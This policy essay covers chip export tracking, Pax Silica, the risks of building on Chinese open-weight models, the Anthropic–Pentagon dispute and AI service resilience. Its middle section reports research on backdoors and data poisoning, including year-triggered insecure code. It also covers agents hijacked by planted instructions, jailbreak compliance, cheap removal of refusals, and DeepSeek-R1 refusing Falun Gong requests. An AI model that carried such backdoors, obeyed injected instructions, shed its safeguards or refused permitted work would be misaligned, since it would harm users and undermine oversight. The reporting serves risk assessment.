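The committee's version of the Chip Security Act, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require the Commerce Department to mandate a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips within a year of the law's passage. The department would choose the mechanism, which would not have to be a signal from the chip, so this version is milder than the bill's reputation as a tracking law suggests. The department could instead accept periodic inspections or, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), legal attestations, in which companies vouch for where the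 chips are. Companies would also have to tell the department whenever they could not confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place or found signs of tampering with the mechanism.

Stronger measures could take much longer, perhaps until about four years after the law passed, because the department would have two years to study them and up to two more to require any it approved of. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, and an owner who knows the date can move the evidence before the inspectors arrive. The trade is worldwide, but the Budget Office expects the law to create work for only about ten more federal employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031.

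The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about the claim. The claim is still believable, because independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and Google already tracks its own AI chips across its data centers, as TrendForce notes. Nvidia also sells a monitoring tool that can indicate which country a customer's chips are in.

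A stronger objection is that buyers might not trust a chip that a foreign government can control. Chinese regulators already say they suspect that Nvidia's chips contain such controls. Any new component can also have flaws. Nvidia's chief security officer argued in August 2025 that building backdoors or kill switches into chips would give hackers a permanent weakness to attack.

The risk depends on what the mechanism can do. A component that only signs a number reveals little, though its records would show where a customer's data centers are. One that can turn the chip off is far more dangerous, because anyone who gained control of it could shut down data centers in the United States or an allied country. The Chip Security Act does not require a shutoff capability, but Foster plans a stricter bill next year under which an advanced chip would need a valid license before it could connect. Buyers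 who expect one law to lead to the other may object even to simple location checks.

Supporters of the bill think verification could help sales. The first draft, the *Chip Security Act* (2025) published by Rep. Huizenga's office, suggested that better detection of smuggling would allow looser controls and larger shipments to more countries. Three security companies made a similar case to Congress, but they develop location technology and would profit from the law.

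The bill now has a good chance of passing. Scott endorsed it and two related bills on December 3. Five days later, congressional leaders published the text of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the text contains new chip-tracking requirements. A former White House official told them that it would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Beijing had already denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

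### Pax Silica

The Trump administration is also trying to reduce dependence on China by organizing its allies. The State Department launched Pax Silica on December 12, 2025, when the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed a declaration on secure technology supply chains. About 25 countries, including India, Germany and the United Arab Emirates, had joined by the end of July 2026, along with the European Union.

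The members promise to cooperate on everything from refining minerals to building data centers, and to reduce "coercive dependencies", which plainly refers to China although the declaration does not name it. But the declaration is not binding, and two of the most important places in the chip industry have not signed it. Taiwan took part in the first summit, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, joined as a "non-signing partner". Dutch officials and companies worry that closer alignment with Washington would bring more restrictions on their sales to China.

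So far, Pax Silica has led to more signed agreements than new factories. In early 2026 the United States announced plans to put $250 million into an investment consortium for energy and minerals, which is less than the Pentagon agreed to invest in MP Materials alone. The most concrete project is a planned 4,000-acre industrial zone in the Philippines for making chips and other electronics. In May, a Philippine official said that the United States had asked for its own laws to apply there and for its staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that Manila had refused. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity. Philippine farmers' groups oppose the project because it could take over farmland.

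## Is it risky to build on Chinese open-weight models?

The risk of building on a Chinese open-weight model depends on what the model is used for. A company that runs the model on its own servers and checks its work takes little risk by using it to sort customer complaints. The risk is greater if the model writes software that has to withstand attack, or acts without supervision inside the company's network. The models' growing ability to hack is probably the most serious danger, but it threatens American companies whether or not they use the models.

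### Why American companies use them

The most detailed evidence comes from *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published on November 20, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes what the committees learned from questioning three American companies and reviewing their internal records. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash said it had put 25 families of Chinese models to "non-trivial" use, meaning at least $5,000 in running costs. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a Moonshot model, and the public found out only after an independent developer recognized it.

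Price is a large part of the appeal. Airbnb and DoorDash paid Chinese developers nothing because the weights are free, but someone still has to pay for the chips that run them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put the cost of running Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of leading American models. But Chinese models aren't always cheaper. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025, a small OpenAI model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best at a 35% lower average cost.

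Companies can also train an open-weight model further on their own material, as Airbnb did with a model that summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. CAISI found in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the leading American models by about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, but that gap hardly matters for tasks like this. Companies that want open weights also have few strong American options. In the ranking the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

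Nobody knows how many companies build on Chinese open-weight models. The committees report that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading online library of open models over the previous year. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one engineer may download 20 models and use none, while a single download can serve millions of customers. Memorandum, a newsletter, cites investor Martin Casado's estimate that startups seeking money for products built on open-weight models have about an 80% chance of using Chinese ones. The estimate covers only those startups, though people sometimes quote it as a share of all startups.

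### A downloaded model and a service in China

Questions typed into DeepSeek's own app go to a company in China, where the authorities can demand the company's data. A downloaded model cannot send data to its developer unless other software gives it a way to. A company can run the model on machines with no internet connection. Many companies instead rent servers from an American cloud provider, as Airbnb does, and the data stays in the United States.

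For a hospital or a bank, a Chinese model on its own servers may be more private than a closed American model available only over the internet. The organization still has to secure the software around the model. Some models come with extra code that the user must run, and that code could be malicious. An agent with access to email can also leak data if someone tricks it, wherever it runs.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on servers that CAISI controlled rather than using Z.ai's service, so its findings describe what an American company would get by doing the same.

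### Hidden and biased behavior

In the September 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. CAISI ran downloaded copies, so the bias was in the weights, not just in a filter on DeepSeek's website. The bias would matter a great deal in a history tutor but very little in a program that sorts receipts.

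Political training might also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. In a study published in November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike tested this by giving DeepSeek-R1 a set of 50 coding tasks, each in 121 versions. Some versions mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive but that were irrelevant to the code the model had to write. CrowdStrike sent each version five times, for a total of 30,250 requests, and used another AI model to look for security flaws in the results.

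R1 wrote insecure code 19% of the time when the request mentioned no sensitive subject, and 27.2% of the time when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused about 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, while Western models almost always complied.

CrowdStrike suggested that training R1 to follow Chinese content rules might have given it negative associations with certain subjects, and that worse code was a side effect. It did not conclude that DeepSeek intended to sabotage anyone's code. R1 was released in January 2025, and newer models may behave differently. For most American companies, the 19% figure matters more, because few of them write software involving subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Given that figure, a company should probably check all its AI-written code for flaws, and those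 checks would also catch many of the additional flaws linked to sensitive subjects.

A deliberate backdoor would be harder to find. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, AISI and Britain's Alan Turing Institute showed that planting one takes little material. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on data that included documents in which a particular phrase was followed by gibberish. Their aim was a harmless backdoor that would let the model answer normally until the phrase appeared in a prompt, then make it produce gibberish.

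In this experiment, model size made almost no difference to the number of such documents an attacker needed. About 250 worked at every size, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison.

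The result does not show that Chinese models have backdoors. It applies equally to American developers, who also train on text from the open internet, where anyone can leave poisoned documents. A developer that wanted a backdoor in its own model could use as many poisoned documents as it liked. The experiment also does not show whether so few documents would be enough for a model with trillions of parameters, or for a backdoor more useful to a spy than one that makes the model produce gibberish.

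An earlier experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), came closer to what a spy might want. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training afterwards did not remove the behavior, so an American company that trains a Chinese model further for its own purposes shouldn't assume that the extra training would erase a backdoor.

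Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese developer planted a backdoor in an open-weight model. This is only mildly reassuring, because ordinary tests would probably miss one. But a developer with customers around the world would lose a great deal if someone found a backdoor, and it could never rule that out with so many people studying the same weights.

### Hijacking and misuse

In CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow hostile instructions planted in material they read. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords. The DeepSeek model also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, compared with 8% for the American models.

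Those figures are still cited even though the models they describe are outdated. A June 2026 report from CNAS (2026) warned that DeepSeek-based agents "are 12 times more likely" to obey malicious instructions, and The Washington Times (2026) repeated the claim. By then, the model CAISI had tested was more than a year old.

Newer results are much better for at least one Chinese developer. In July 2026, CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2. None achieved any of the four goals CAISI gave the attacker. CAISI then used an automated system to invent attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

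A company choosing a model should look at tests of that particular model and version, because the developer's nationality is a poor guide to how easily attackers can hijack the model. The company can also limit the damage from a hijacking by restricting what an agent built on the model is allowed to do, which is sensible with American models too.

GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were less consistent. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of the ten tasks that involved building an attack from a known software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than American models did. These differences matter less than they would for a closed model, since anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

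### Depending on a Chinese supplier

A supplier of open weights has less power over its customers than a supplier of a closed model. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under an MIT license, which lets anyone use and modify the model, even commercially. If Z.ai stopped publishing models, every existing copy would still run. Grogan argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) that this also makes open weights attractive to governments, because a vendor cannot withdraw weights they already hold.

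The supplier can withhold future versions. A model that trails the leading models by six months today will trail by 18 months a year from now if nothing replaces it. The committees' chairmen warn that prices and terms are already changing. Some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to the best Chinese models. The chairmen also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which means making the technology hard to switch away from.

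Changes may also come for commercial reasons. Leading Chinese developers are losing money, and the chairmen say that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing help keep them going. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a study of four Chinese model families, found it uncertain whether their developers can turn wide adoption into lasting businesses. Developers might start charging high prices for models that are now free, or stop releasing them, even without an order from Beijing.

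Competition among Chinese developers gives customers some protection. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. DeepSeek V4 had replaced it by April, and in June GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model from any country. A customer who dislikes one company's new terms can switch to another company's model, unless the Chinese government restricts all of them at once.

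How hard it would be to stop using a Chinese model depends on how deeply a company has built it into its products. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately. A six-month delay is an inconvenience for a food delivery company but could be much harder for a power company to manage.

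### Hacking ability that anyone can download

Chinese open-weight models became much better at hacking during the summer of 2026. One measure is ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets toward a working attack when given a known flaw. It uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser.

| Model | Availability in 2026 | Score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
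| GLM-5.2 | Open weights, June | 21–24% | CAISI; UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open weights, July | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open weights, August | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed, selected users, April | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed, selected users, June | 78.0% | Z.ai |

The testers may have set up the test differently, so small differences mean little. Z.ai also produced its own figures, which Baptista and Chen reported. But an unnamed American developer reached a similar conclusion in September. According to the chairmen, it found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks at about the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen take this as proof that Chinese models no longer stay "safely six months behind" in hacking. But a five-month gap fits the existing pattern,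 since AISI had already measured a gap of four to seven months. It is more worrying that a model five months behind can now apparently build complete attacks.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on attacking a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models succeeded in six or seven. On average, K3 reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

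The models' limited safeguards are cheap to remove. The committees cite a test in which GLM-5.3's refusal rate fell from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400, an amount a criminal group could cover with one successful theft.

In one real case, whose details are still unclear, attackers broke into South Korean banks and other financial companies starting in late September 2026. By October 14, regulators had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). CrowdStrike linked the campaign to an unidentified attacker who apparently speaks Chinese and wanted money. The attacker reportedly used ARTEX, an automated Chinese tool for testing network defenses, together with a DeepSeek model and GLM-5.3 (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*).

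The attacker also used Grok 4.6, an American model, and Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for running coding agents. The published accounts do not establish how much each contributed, or whether the attacks would have failed without the Chinese models. Weak defenses probably helped the attacker. By October 8, regulators had reviewed 555 financial firms and found security deficiencies at 130, nearly a quarter. The House chairmen call the episode "an early warning", which seems fair, but the episode does not prove that the Chinese government was involved.

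The Korean banks did not need to adopt a Chinese model to be attacked with one. Criminals would still have GLM-5.3 even if every American company deleted its copy. The hacking danger therefore bears on whether developers should publish such models at all, but it is a weak reason for Airbnb not to use one to answer guests' questions.

Chinese developers have begun to take the danger seriously, at least in public. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Z.ai said the model's hacking skill had developed faster than it expected. The delay was short, and strengthened refusals do little good in a model that anyone can retrain.

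Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes how the company reduced the model's offensive skills before publishing the weights, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. This works better for open weights than training a model to refuse, because a user has to supply the missing knowledge rather than just remove the refusals.

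The filtering did not make the model harmless. AISI recorded no refusals when it tested the published version, and the model still matched an American model from June in attacks on simulated networks. General programming skill is probably enough for a lot of hacking, and no developer wants to remove that skill.

### Is this Huawei again?

The House committees presented five findings:

- Chinese open-weight models are already common in the American economy and hard to track.
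- Companies choose them for their price, flexibility and performance, and lack a competitive American alternative.
- Much of the models' apparent progress comes from American models' outputs, with help from American firms that sell training data.
- Beijing encourages free distribution in order to make other countries dependent.
- The risks are growing, and ordinary tests may miss some of them.

In the parts of the report that Bot Mutiny reviewed, the committees do not accuse the three companies of breaking the law. They describe the companies as examples of a wider trend, and their recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal systems.

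The chairmen compare Chinese open-weight models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 a House committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks, but small rural telephone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove and replace it.

The economic half of the comparison is convincing. A cheap product that works well spreads faster than concern about its origin, and each buyer ignores the risk to everyone else. The telephone companies behaved in much this way. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, predicts in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) that companies and utilities adopting AI will also put lower upfront costs ahead of security, "as always".

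The technical half of the comparison with Huawei is weaker. Huawei's equipment carried other people's calls and data and needed maintenance and software updates from Huawei for years after the sale, whereas a downloaded model processes only the data its owner gives it and needs nothing further from its maker. Replacing network equipment meant sending crews to thousands of towers, while DoorDash estimated that replacing a model would take six months of software work in its hardest case.

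The chairmen reply that a model is harder to find than a radio, because anyone can download it, change it, rename it and build it into another product. They are right, as Cursor's customers discovered. A company could be using a Chinese model without knowing it, and so could not decide whether the risk was acceptable. This is a good reason to require companies to disclose which models their products contain, but a less convincing reason for removing every model whose origin is already known.

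### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights took the opposing view in a joint statement on July 24, 2026, arguing that defenders need capable models they can inspect themselves and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

Banning Americans from using Chinese open-weight models would mainly take them away from people who obey the law, because attackers will use them anyway. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to organizations it has vetted, which leaves out most of the hospitals, town governments and small utilities that attackers find easiest to break into. Security staff at these organizations can download GLM-5.3 and have it search their own systems for weaknesses, without sending a list of them to an outside company.

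Open weights can be inspected only in a limited sense. Nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code, and researchers cannot yet rule out a hidden trigger by looking inside. But anyone can run unlimited tests on a copy that the developer cannot quietly change afterwards. CAISI's evaluations depended on this.

Events in June 2026 had already supported the argument about single points of failure. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US government required Anthropic to obtain licenses before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, which would not have happened with a downloaded model.

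An open-weight model can also be a single point of failure. *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen by March 2026 (Luong, 2026). A flaw in Qwen could persist in many of these models, and no central operator could fix them all.

These arguments apply to open weights in general, and an equally good American model would offer the same benefits without the worry about Beijing. For now, American developers keep their best models closed, so a defender who wants the most capable open-weight model usually has to take a Chinese one. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

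Money influences both sides. Signatories of the July statement whose businesses host, customize or build on open-weight models gain when the best ones are free, as do the nearly 200 startups that wrote to the US government to oppose restrictions on Chinese models. *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026), published by the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, presents the startups' letter as a "vote of confidence" in China's models, but the startups argued that they need access to open models from anywhere.

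Closed-model developers lose customers to free models and have been prominent in warning about them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The House committees also consulted frontier developers, one of which supplied the comparison between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. Z.ai's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 supports that comparison, since it is only about three points below the score CAISI measured for Mythos Preview.

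## What keeps AI available when a supplier or a site fails?

An organization can keep its AI running through a failure if it has a second system ready that the same event cannot stop. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models after a contract dispute. On March 1, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf, disrupting banks and payment services. Better protection for model weights would not have helped in either case.

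### What a second service is worth

A service that works 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 of the 8,760 hours in a year. Suppose a hospital pays for two such services from different companies and can use either one. If their outages are independent, meaning that a failure of one doesn't make a failure of the other more likely, both are down 0.5% of 0.5% of the time. The hospital would then have neither service for about 13 minutes a year, 1/200 of the downtime with one service.

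The improvement shrinks quickly if the two services rent computers in the same cloud region (a group of data centers in one area) or depend on the same power source, because a single outage then stops both.

| Share of each service's downtime that has a common cause | Time per year when neither works |
|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes |
| One-tenth | 4.6 hours |
| Half | 22 hours |
| All | 44 hours |

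A legal order can also stop several suppliers at once. In June 2026, an American licensing order led Anthropic to switch off two models. A European company that used OpenAI as its backup would still have had a working supplier, but a broader order could have stopped both.

The 13-minute figure also assumes that switching takes no time. If the first service's 44 hours of downtime came in 20 separate outages, and the hospital's staff took half an hour to notice each one and switch, the hospital would lose ten hours a year. Regular drills shorten the delay and can show whether the second service has enough capacity, though they can't fully imitate a real outage, when the failed service's other customers may be switching too.

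### Copies, updates and fallbacks

An organization that runs a copy of the model on its own machines does not depend on the supplier's servers. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model. Developers of closed models sometimes allow it for governments, and the Pentagon's use of Claude is unusually well documented because it became the subject of a court case.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic supplies a version of Claude called Claude Gov, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before approving. Once installed, the model does not change on its own. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Nobody can patch the model like ordinary software, so updating it means replacing it with a newly trained one.

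This arrangement lets the customer test a new version on a small part of its work and keep the old one until the new one has proved reliable. That would limit the damage from a faulty update like the one that grounded Delta's flights in 2024. While the customer waits, however, it may remain exposed to weaknesses that the new version fixes.

A private copy still needs chips and electricity, so an organization that cannot tolerate an outage needs a second copy in another region. The fallback can be less capable than the main system. It could be a smaller model that handles only urgent work, or staff who still know how to do the job by hand.

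### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

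In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile because they implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security.

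Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered all agencies to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on them. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. Anthropic was formally designated a supply-chain risk on March 3, under laws from 2010 and 2018. This designation lets the Pentagon keep a company's products out of sensitive systems, even when they arrive through another contractor.

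### Two laws and two rulings

Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., so Anthropic had to sue there as well as in California.

In California on August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The 2010 law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or "subvert" a military system. Lin read this as covering secret acts, not a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms. She also found that the law did not allow Hegseth to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. A message that Under Secretary Emil Michael sent Anthropic on March 4, the day after the designation, also counted against the Pentagon. He wrote of a new contract,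 "I think we are very close here."

The appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group, explains that the 2018 law also covers anyone who might "manipulate" a system. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully controlling something, with or without bad intent, so Anthropic's motives did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for "nefarious actors" who use deception.

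The rulings conflict partly because of the difference in wording, but the courts also disagree about the Constitution. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority found that Hegseth had not exceeded any constitutional limit. In April, the same appeals court had refused to suspend the designation and was reluctant to supervise how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

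The designation under the 2018 law has remained in force. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reports that Michael said on September 3 that Anthropic was still a designated risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The full court has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch since 2018.

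### Who should control a military system

The Pentagon mainly argues that a commander must know before an operation that the software will be available for any lawful use. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If that account is right, the Pentagon's objection is serious, because there may be no time for a phone call during an attack. Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. The government's lawyer told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

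The Pentagon's technical argument is weaker. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or change it during an operation. After Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no access to installed models, the Pentagon's lawyers argued instead that the company might poison a future version. That is possible in principle because, although Lin noted that the Pentagon tests every new model, ordinary tests could miss a hidden trigger. However, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. It therefore makes sense to take precautions against a poisoned update from any supplier, such as comparing the updated model's answers with those of another company's model.

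Anthropic's lawyer argued that if the Pentagon did not trust the company, it could stop buying from it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Beyond ending a contract, the designation led more than 100 business customers to contact Anthropic with worries about being associated with it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

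Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, warns that other American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, similarly argues that companies will hesitate to sell to the military if ordinary license terms can make them a security risk. Only a few companies build frontier models, so losing even one would noticeably reduce the Pentagon's choice.

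There is little evidence so far that suppliers are leaving. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and Hegseth said other suppliers had never raised such concerns. But the government apparently still wanted Anthropic's best work. The NSA had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos by April, according to press reports cited in Lin's order.

The Pentagon has good reason to insist on control over the systems it uses, but it could get that control by refusing contracts whose limits it dislikes. The designation is hard to justify as a way to make military AI more dependable, because it put one of the few leading suppliers off limits and did not change the risk of poisoned updates from the others.

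### What NSPM-11 changes

In June 2026 Trump turned much of the Pentagon's position into general policy for the military and intelligence agencies. Section 2(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires them to ensure that no company or adversary has the "capability" to disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

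Section 3(b) directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law permits. The requirement also applies to subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them. Section 4(a) gives agencies 120 days to update their purchasing rules so they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors.

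The word "capability" suggests that section 2(c) is mainly about technical control. A copy that the supplier cannot reach would satisfy most of it, and according to Lin, Claude Gov was already such a copy. But the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets the memorandum as ordering agencies to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. If agencies follow that interpretation, section 3(b) will work against section 4(a), because the government will drop suppliers while trying to add them.

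Section 2(c) also puts companies and adversaries in the same sentence, though they require different remedies. The agencies can bind a supplier by contract, but they need working copies of their AI systems elsewhere in case an enemy bombs a data center.

### How hard it is to change models

The order to drop Claude was an unplanned test of how quickly large organizations can do without a model. Turning Claude off was easy. The government's personnel office blocked access immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. But on March 2, three days after the order, the Department of Health and Human Services was still telling its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which an organization should do before it loses a supplier.

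Replacing a model takes longer when it is part of other software. The Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, but a temporary injunction from Judge Lin interrupted the government's removal of Claude in late March. Trade associations told the court that some contractors would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, but the order does not give the time or cost. DoorDash estimated that replacing its most deeply embedded Chinese model would also take up to six months. The Pentagon's figure is a deadline and DoorDash's is an estimate, so neither is a measured replacement time.

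Switching to a backup model is difficult partly because models respond differently to the same instructions. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. An organization that switched to an unfamiliar model in an emergency could have the same problem with nobody available to help. It can reduce this risk by regularly running a sample of its real work through the backup model and checking the answers.

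Classified work adds another delay, because the government must approve any new supplier. The vetting for Anthropic's top-secret clearance took 18 months. A company that has not already gone through such a process is of little use as a backup, however good its model is. Section 4(a)'s call for several vendors could therefore help a great deal, but mainly if agencies approve those vendors before a crisis.

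### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, which are separate data centers meant to take over from one another after a local fire or power cut. On March 1, 2026, the day after the US-Israeli war on Iran began, drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A third strike landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the UAE strikes disabled two of the region's three zones at once, so standard backup plans that rely on several zones in one region failed.

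This is the problem of common causes from the downtime example. An electrical fire in one building is unlikely to affect the others, but an attacker can deliberately target all of them. Customers who kept a working copy in another part of the world were better protected, though Amazon leaves them to arrange that themselves.

404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* reports that about 60 Amazon services went down in the region. The outages affected banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud, but the military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its work.

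The emergency response added to the disruption. Morocco World News reported that firefighters cut power to one burning site and its generators, and that water used to fight the fire caused further damage. Backup generators cannot keep a site running during a fire if firefighters have to shut them down.

Amazon first expected full restoration to take at least a day. By March 3 it was warning that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* reports that drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later that month, while Amazon was still moving customers' work to other regions. On March 24, Amazon's status page still listed services in Bahrain as disrupted, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption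 amidst ongoing war* (2026). Amazon had not updated that entry since March 3, so it is weak evidence of how much was working by March 24, and the full length of the outage remains unclear.

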